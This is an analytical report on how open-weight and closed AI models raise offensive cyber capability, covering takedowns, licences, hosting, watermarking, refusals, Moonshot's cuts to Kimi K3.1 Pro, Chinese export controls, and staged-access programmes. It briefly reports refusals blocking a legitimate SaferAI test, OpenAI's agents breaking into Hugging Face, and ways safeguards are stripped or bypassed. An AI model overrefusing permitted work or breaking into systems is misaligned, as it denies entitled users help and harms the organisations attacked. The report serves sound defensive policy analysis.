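Fortra's copyright complaints got some of the more public cracked copies of Cobalt Strike taken down, but others kept circulating. A site that hosts models could also delete one, and some novices would probably not look for it elsewhere. But AISI points out that people can redistribute their copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

People also alter models and publish the results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and a group called QuantTrio has since published a compressed version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*. If Moonshot deleted its own files, that version would still be available. A site that wanted to remove the model would have to find every variant, and other sites might not cooperate.

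Deletion is most useful soon after a leak, when few people have a copy. It is much less useful when a developer has announced a model and encouraged people to download it.

### Licences that criminals don't break

Microsoft and Fortra could go to court because anyone running a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike was infringing copyright. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. A criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to attack people breaks the law but not the licence, so Z.ai has no copyright claim like Fortra's.

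Kimi K3 has a stricter licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that it puts commercial obligations on companies that sell the model as a service. Those terms don't address misuse, but a developer could similarly require hosts to check their customers and watch for attacks. Most hosts are companies with addresses and bank accounts, so a developer could enforce such terms against them much more easily than against a gang. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which might weaken any claim. Misuse could also move to models with looser licences, such as GLM-5.3.

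### Companies that host models

Hosts have some power over attackers because large models need so much memory. The weights alone take up roughly

$$\text{memory in bytes} \approx \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 2.5 bits each, they take up about 875 gigabytes, and QuantTrio says its compressed version runs on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Few novices could buy such a server, though a gang as rich as Conti easily could. Smaller models need less hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at 2.5 bits each would take up about 100 gigabytes and fit on a single H200.

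Paying a host for each request is much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The closed models it compared them with cost about $85. An attacker who pays this way doesn't need special hardware, but the host can read the requests and close the account. If the attacker rents whole servers instead, the company renting them out knows who is paying but usually doesn't see what they ask the model.

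A few hosts handle a very large amount of traffic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Pressure on a few such companies would therefore affect a large share of all use, but the companies would struggle to pick out the attackers. If the average request used 10,000 tokens, Fireworks would receive four billion requests a day, and a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 400,000 false alarms daily.

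Not all hosts filter requests. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and on another company's service that had no such filter. A customer blocked by one host can try a less careful one. The Cobalt Strike takedowns had a similar limit, because US courts could not give orders to foreign hosts. Pressure on hosts would probably stop some novices and inconvenience other customers, but it wouldn't affect attackers with their own hardware.

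### Watermarks in outputs and weights

A developer can watermark a model's output by making some words slightly more likely than others. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, and then gives the favoured ones a small boost. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is favoured each time, and $g$ of the $T$ tokens in a text are favoured, the strength of the evidence is

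$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose that half of the vocabulary is favoured, and 130 of the 200 tokens in a text are favoured ones. Then $z$ is about 4.2, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. If 13 of 20 tokens are favoured, the proportion is the same but $z$ is only about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high in about one text in eight.

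Such a watermark is hard to detect in an attack. Many commands are only a few words long, and there may be only one correct way to write them. Programmers usually convert source code into machine code before using it, which destroys the pattern of tokens. A watermarked phishing email would be easier to recognise, unless somebody had rewritten it.

The software that generates the text usually applies the watermark, so people who download an open-weight model can avoid it by choosing different software. Developers can instead train the model to favour certain words whatever software it runs on, but users can then change the model through further training.

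Even a watermark that survived all this would identify only the model. Everyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the same weights, so it would be no better at linking attacks to one group than the watermark in a widely shared cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. It could still help researchers estimate how often attackers use open-weight models, which is very hard to do now.

Developers can also watermark the weights themselves by making small changes that barely affect how the model behaves. If a developer gave a few partners separately marked copies before the public release, it could trace a leak to one partner's copy, much as Chetan Nayak traced his leaked Brute Ratel licence. Investigators would normally need the leaked file to do this. After a public release, the mark could help show that a company was selling a model derived from another developer's, but it wouldn't show who had used the model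 in an attack.

### Detecting the attack instead of the model

Defenders can stop a break-in without knowing which model the attacker used. AI agents still do much of their work with older tools such as Metasploit, and detection rules for those tools work just as well when a model is giving the commands. Patches and multi-factor authentication also work just as well, and multi-factor authentication would have kept the FortiGate attacker out of many of the firewalls.

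Rules that look for particular code may become less useful as models get better at rewriting programs. A gang that once needed a programmer to disguise a library could ask a model for a new version each time. Rules based on behaviour should last longer, because an intruder who wants a company's stored passwords has to reach the machine that holds them, and that leaves traces whoever or whatever wrote the program.

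Published tests don't measure how well models avoid detection. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the next leading open model completed a simulated attack. A well-defended company would be a harder target, but the tests don't show how much harder.

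### Refusals

Frameworks were sold or given away with their full abilities, apart from weakened trial versions such as Cobalt Strike's. AI developers can do more to prevent misuse before release, most commonly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. But people who download the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them, often easily. They also run the model without the filters that a closed service can add around it.

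Some open-weight models barely have such safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability. Safeguards also barely interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

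UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the model's weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, they found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

One reason to train a model to refuse, even though users can undo the training, is that many won't bother or won't know how. Many attackers never changed Cobalt Strike's default settings, and refusals might likewise stop a novice who gives up at the first obstacle. But once somebody publishes a version without the refusals, anyone can use it. The attacker in the Talos logs who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model.

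Refusals in closed models fail too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once the companies know about such weaknesses, they can fix them for every user, whereas an open-weight developer can fix them only in future releases.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to reduce the ability itself. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by November 4. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training.

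*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the cyber work. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model supplied. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking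 skills*, adds that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The widely reported cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a sixth of what the model had gained since K3. One likely reason is that writing an exploit draws on the same skills as other difficult programming, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills.

An attacker can also make up for some of the loss by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model's chance of success on a single attempt, $p$, would be about 42.5%:

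$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.81$$

At least one of five attempts would then succeed about 94% of the time, which is higher than the uncut version's success rate over three attempts. This overstates how much retrying helps, because real tasks differ and some may be beyond the model no matter how often it tries. But each attempt takes little compute, and people who have the weights can also train the model further.

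Moonshot said it made the cuts because it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Uplift should be measured by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models that attackers can download, not with closed models, which come with monitoring and bans that attackers may want to avoid. Moonshot's own test included one such downloadable model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. K3.1 Pro would have scored about five points higher than V4.1-Flash without the cuts, but scored about five points lower with them. So the cuts may have removed most of the uplift in writing exploits for attackers who already had V4.1-Flash. This is a better argument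 for what Moonshot did than the one the company gave, though it rests on a single test, and K3.1 Pro may be more useful than V4.1-Flash for the rest of an attack.

In the joint British and American assessment, the earlier K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It failed to run its own code in all 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in an average of 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it more consistent than GLM-5.2 over long sessions but clearly behind the best closed models. These independent tests can't show what Moonshot's cuts achieved, because K3 was an earlier model. Someone outside the company would need to test both versions of K3.1 Pro, including the unpublished one, to measure that.

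The cuts also hurt defenders. A tester has to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and the released model fails at this twice as often as the uncut version. The removed material presumably also included a lot about protecting systems, since people write about attack and defence in the same places. Moonshot's exploit test didn't measure how well the model repairs flaws, so the size of this loss is unknown. Attackers and defenders can both use V4.1-Flash instead, except for defenders whose employers allow only certain other models.

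Z.ai, by contrast, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, then withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave those partners some time to prepare but did not make the released model any less capable.

### China's draft export controls

Most developers of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so China's rules may matter more than any other country's. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

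On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding flaws. The government cited the danger to critical infrastructure, defence companies and its own core systems.

The draft would restrict open-source releases much less. Another AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), reported that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft also would not cover access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies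 in advance until a final list takes effect.

The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall a published model. It resembles the American exemption for published software, which lets developers take most software outside the export rules by publishing it. But a Chinese developer might need a licence before publishing, which would give officials a last chance to ask about a model's cyber abilities while the answer could still make a difference.

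The effect of this depends on whether officials would count a general model as a tool for discovering flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro is very good at exploiting flaws, but its developer presents it as a model for coding, 3D design and financial research. The exemption might also encourage companies to publish models before the rules take effect.

The United States has no equivalent check on open releases. According to The Next Web, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

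### Where the comparison with frameworks breaks down

An old copy of a model can attack new flaws, which makes models more dangerous than frameworks in one important respect. Someone with a 2020 copy of Metasploit has no ready-made exploit for a flaw discovered in 2026. In Moonshot's test, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote exploits for recently disclosed flaws when given the source code and a hint. It should be able to do the same next year for flaws of similar difficulty. Withholding new versions of Cobalt Strike helped defenders because they had had time to study the old ones, but they can't study an exploit that nobody has written yet.

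Models are also more general than penetration testing frameworks. A model can write convincing emails in the victim's language, sort through stolen files or repair a broken script, which a framework doesn't do, and the FortiGate attacker used AI for several such tasks. This generality also makes models harder to regulate. A government could name Cobalt Strike in a rule without affecting anyone outside security, but a rule against Kimi K3.1 Pro would affect a great many programmers and office workers.

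Large models need a lot of computing power, which helps defenders. Metasploit runs on an ordinary laptop, and a thousand criminals can use it at once for free. Each attack with a large model uses expensive chips for minutes or hours, so attackers have to pay for every additional target. But prices are falling quickly and are already very low compared with a ransom.

Newer models also soon surpass older ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. By late July, Kimi K3 had beaten it in the British and American assessment, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models. If defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws, older models will find fewer flaws to exploit, but only in organisations that install the fixes. Criminals used old copies of Cobalt Strike successfully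 for years because so many of their victims were poorly defended, and the same victims will be vulnerable to old models.

### The case for open weights

Open weights let defenders use a capable model without sending confidential data to another company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions logs and reports of unfixed flaws as material that can't easily leave an organisation's own systems. A hospital or a defence ministry may have a legal duty to keep such material in-house, so an open-weight model may be the only kind it can realistically use. An organisation that runs its own model has to control access and keep records itself, which a service would otherwise do.

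Nobody can take a downloaded model away either. AISI lists this among the benefits, since a provider can't change or retire a model its users already have. Users of a closed model can lose access to it. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. A security team in Kenya or Brazil that had built its work around Fable 5 would have had good reason to switch.

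Closed developers also decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and almost all the firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were American. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals stopped a legitimate test by SaferAI, a safety organisation, and could equally stop one by a small testing firm unknown to Anthropic. MDSec's minimum order for Nighthawk similarly shut out freelancers. HD Moore released Metasploit so that ordinary defenders would have tools as good as the attackers', and that reason applies at least as strongly to releasing models.

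Open models can also cost these defenders less. On tasks that both models in a pair could solve reliably, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the other pair, it paid $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Moonshot argues that open models could help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and at 28 cents a task even volunteers could afford to do this.

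Researchers need open weights too. AISI uses them for some of its safety research because certain experiments require looking inside a model or changing it. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

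Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The evidence on slow patching supports him. Finding more flaws doesn't help a hospital much if it can't fix the ones it already knows about, though it does help the companies that write its software, provided the hospital eventually installs their updates.

Most of the attackers that investigators have studied used commercial services, and several capable open-weight models are already permanently public. Withholding another model that is no better at attacks than those would deprive defenders of its benefits while barely hindering attackers. This argument is convincing for a model that is clearly weaker than what attackers can already download. It is less convincing when each model slightly exceeds the last, because the small increases add up. Moonshot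 and DeepSeek could both truthfully say that they were adding little to what was available, yet between them the best open score on a test like Moonshot's rose from 33% to over 80% in a few months.

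## How much protection does staged access buy?

Staged access probably keeps the most dangerous hacking abilities away from most attackers for a few months. Approved customers never receive a copy of the model, so the developer can cut off an impostor, which sellers of penetration testing frameworks could seldom do. But the protection ends when an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Many organisations need longer than that to fix their systems.

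### Who gets in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing. The think tank analysis *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (IAPS) describes the members as a few major technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the first group at about 50 organizations. The 150 that joined in June included power, water and healthcare companies.

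In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three of the program's tiers include the company's most capable models. The tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards block.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
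| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | 25 | None |

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists what they must prove. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, has two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. Organisations in the upper two tiers must also attest that they run background checks. The US government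 helps review every application for Specialized Access.

The protection depends heavily on the access tier. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's own test of its safeguards against multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt in the public version, and 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but an impostor who gets Red Team Access otherwise gets nearly everything the model can do.

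OpenAI's Daybreak programme now offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to customers who already had approval, and OpenAI will remove the model from its service for developers on February 1, 2027. In August, the company launched two successor tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around some general models, and both organisations and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, and only organisations can apply.

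Removing the filters does little by itself, because the general models are also trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, carried out 95.0%.

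GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research setup. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's cyber capability "Critical" under its own safety framework, one step above its predecessor's rating. Even Daybreak Red customers need separate approval to use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the slow start to concern that the model could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

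Both companies started with a few organisations and later admitted many more. They also offer the public versions of their strongest models with safeguards on. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with cyber and biology safeguards added to Fable. Anthropic therefore now mainly restricts who can use the model without those safeguards, and the protection depends on how well they hold up in public use.

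### What a service can do that a seller couldn't

Fortra could screen a customer before a sale, but it couldn't watch what the customer did with Cobalt Strike afterwards. Anthropic keeps data on how members of its programme use the models, and by default, people review the cases its automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

Monitoring has gaps. Some organisations are allowed to use the models internally without Anthropic keeping their data, which makes it harder to investigate later. Authorised testers also do much the same things as criminals, but the developer knows what it approved each customer to do. Anthropic's basic approval covers only work on the customer's own systems, apart from independent research such as bug bounties, so an approved hospital that starts attacking a bank should stand out. A testing firm with permission to work for clients is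 harder to judge, because its legitimate work involves attacking other organisations' networks.

Revoking access limits how much stolen access can build up. Suppose criminals get into ten approved accounts a year, and the developer closes each one after seven days. The average number of accounts in their hands at any time is

$$\frac{10 \times 7}{365} \approx 0.19$$

If they instead stole ten copies of a program each year and nobody could disable them, they would have 30 after three years.

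OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in as little as 5 hours 18 minutes, at a computing cost of about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that speed, one stolen account could run more than 30 such attacks in a week, even if it ran them one at a time. Developers need to notice misuse within hours to stop most of the damage.

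### The old escape routes and their new equivalents

Criminals got hold of licensed frameworks in several ways, and most of those have an equivalent for closed models.

| How frameworks escaped | Equivalent for a closed model | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked trial version | Getting around the public version's safeguards | Fix the weakness for all users |
| Purchase through a front company | Approval for a front company | Watch its use and close the account |
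| Licence stolen from a customer | Stolen account | Make credentials expire, close the account |
| Cracked or leaked copy | Leaked weights | Almost nothing after the leak |
| Free rival with similar features | Imitation by training on outputs | Block harmful outputs, limit bulk use |

A gang using a front company would have to work harder than the former Conti members who reportedly used front companies to buy Brute Ratel. Because of the one-year rule, it couldn't register a company and get Red Team Access as a small firm a week later. A rich gang could set up a company well in advance, or pay a real one to apply, as Conti apparently did for Cobalt Strike. The gang would then have to keep its attacks looking like authorised work for as long as it wanted the account.

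**Stolen accounts** are probably the bigger problem, since attackers already use them to reach ordinary closed models. Anthropic's programme makes customers replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI told individual members to use hardware security keys from September, and it accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its developer service only from internet addresses the customer has registered. These rules make a stolen password much less useful, but they help less if the attacker controls an approved employee's computer, because the requests then come from the right machine.

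**Leaked weights** are the one route that a developer can't close afterwards. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply to download the weights of its language model LLaMA. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta got some copies taken down, but others kept spreading, much as cracked copies of Cobalt Strike had. In July, Meta released the next version for anyone to download.

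LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so its leak is little evidence of the harm a leaked model could do now, but it shows how quickly vetting fails when every approved person receives a copy. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid that risk by running the models themselves or through cloud companies. A thief would have to break into the computers that run the models or recruit an insider. Fewer groups could do that, though a determined state might.

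**Imitation** involves asking a stronger model many questions and training another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. It doesn't require a break-in. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and training a small version of LLaMA on them. The resulting model followed instructions much better than the original.

The US government has accused Moonshot of doing this on a far larger scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The article suggests that this training could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack requests, so a model trained on Fable's outputs would have few examples of such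 attacks to learn from.

If that is right, the safeguards slow rival developers as well as criminals. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote exploits far better than K3 even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training, so blocking the attack examples may delay an imitator only slightly.

### A lag of four to seven months

Open-weight models would trail the best closed ones for a while even if nobody vetted customers. Staged access affects whether attackers can use the closed models during that lag, so the lag is roughly the longest time it can deny them a given ability.

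AISI measured the lag by looking for the older closed model that each new open model matched. It used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking encryption and working out how a program functions. Eighteen were set at the level of people with technical training but little security experience, 25 at the level of people with one to three years of experience, 19 at three to ten years, and eight at the level of experts with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task.

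GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", its 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

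The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the most capable closed models even at its release, so DeepSeek's lag behind the best closed models on long attacks must be more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

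The true lag could be shorter. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and attackers might. The open models were also much cheaper to run, although AISI based that comparison on the developers' advertised prices but ran them through other companies.

American tests gave broadly similar results. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind, but that estimate covered all kinds of ability.

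A lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. AISI tracks how long a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long:

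$$2^{7/4.7} \approx 2.8$$

With AISI's previous estimate of an eight-month doubling time, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than either estimate predicted. AISI warned that its lag does not show whether open models will make the same jump.

### Kimi K3 on the same network

Tests of the next leading open model, Kimi K3, give a partial measure of this protection. UK AISI and CAISI ran them in July, about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten.

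Reaching step 17 does not mean that K3 did half the work. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The single success is also hard to interpret, since a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly produce one success in ten. But an attacker can keep trying. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of at least one success:

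$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

K3 did much worse at writing exploits and completed none in the 41 Chrome tasks. It scored 32.2% on them overall, with credit for partial progress, against 76.2% for the leading American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the results challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models.

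K3 might be more useful than the American models to a criminal without approved access, even though it is less capable. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the outer safeguards off, but a criminal without approval has to use them with those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not hinder it in the tests. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and each model started with a foothold inside it, but the institutes concluded that K3 could attack similar real systems on its own.

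Open models have improved since then, and Barry's later comparison put them six to seven months behind. Closed models have improved too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no security team to respond, and Thesis9 says a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

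AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on that network. Until it tests open models, nobody can say how far behind they are on an attack of this difficulty. If the lag is still about six months, an open model could carry out such an attack by the summer of 2027.

### How many systems get fixed in time?

Staged access is useful to defenders only if they use the time to repair their systems. Suppose that approved defenders get a new model, and an equally capable open model appears $L$ days later. The defenders and software makers need $d$ days to find the flaws and release patches. Each organisation then installs the patches after an average of $\tau$ days, with the same chance of doing so on any given day. The share of systems that are fixed when the open model appears is

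$$S = 1 - e^{-(L-d)/\tau}$$

Let $d$ be 60 days. The next table compares quick organisations, which take 60 days on average to install a patch, with slow ones, which take 180. The quick organisations' average is close to the averages in Kenna's data, and the other values are assumptions.

| Lag | Fixed at quick organisations | Fixed at slow organisations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 63% | 28% |
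| 7 months | 92% | 57% |
| 10 months | 98% | 74% |

Shortening the lag from ten months to seven barely affects the quick organisations. If the lag falls to four months, more than a third of the quick organisations' systems and nearly three-quarters of the slow organisations' systems are still open to attack.

Faster patching can make up for a shorter lag. With a lag of four months, an extra month would raise the slow organisations' share from 28% to 39%, while halving the time they take to install a patch would raise it from 28% to 49%.

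These figures are for a single flaw, and an attacker needs only one that works. If a system has ten flaws and each has an independent 92% chance of being fixed, the chance that all ten are fixed is about 43%. One update often fixes several flaws together, so the real chance would usually be higher.

The example also assumes that every flaw gets a patch, but many don't get one in time. Todd cites an Anthropic survey in which Glasswing partners reported finding at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, but fewer than half of the partners surveyed said how many they had fixed. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck looked at Anthropic's separate public list of its own findings. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the list, and 202 of those were marked as fixed.

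That is 7% of the flaws on the list and 0.8% of all findings. The true proportion could be higher, because some fixes may not have reached the list. But if software makers patch only half the flaws before the open model appears, every percentage in the table halves.

Patches also create risk, because attackers can work backwards from them to find the flaws they fix, as exploit_agent did. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to publicly known flaws that have not yet been patched on every device. An organisation that is slow to install a patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before, even if no open model has caught up.

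So far there is little sign that attackers are using the flaws Glasswing found. Garrity found that attackers had exploited two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or its partners. This does not show that the head start worked, because attackers ignore most flaws, however they were found. VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, which is about the usual rate.

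### Defenders outside the programme

Staged access can leave out the people who maintain software that many others depend on. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that staged access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while independent open-source maintainers have to deal with whatever flaws the new tools find. A volunteer may receive hundreds of vulnerability reports and have nobody to help fix the flaws.

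The developers have partly addressed this objection. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers can also apply for Defense Access as individuals. Scanning suits maintainers better than an account alone because it doesn't require them to learn a new tool, but someone still has to write, test and release the fixes.

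People outside the upper tiers also get much less capable help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models had often refused requests from many defenders. The lower tiers reduce refusals for routine defence, but a freelance penetration tester can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Excluding freelancers probably stops some criminals, but it also shuts out some honest testers, who may turn to open-weight models instead.

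### Who decides?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on their staff, data and infrastructure, now also need an AI developer's approval to use those tools.

The developers have a conflict of interest, because they also sell security products. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and Daybreak includes tools that scan code and prepare patches. A firm that wants to build a competing product on the strongest models needs permission from one of these companies. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. That rule makes sense for security, since it would be hard to vet every customer's own customers, but it also keeps some competitors out.

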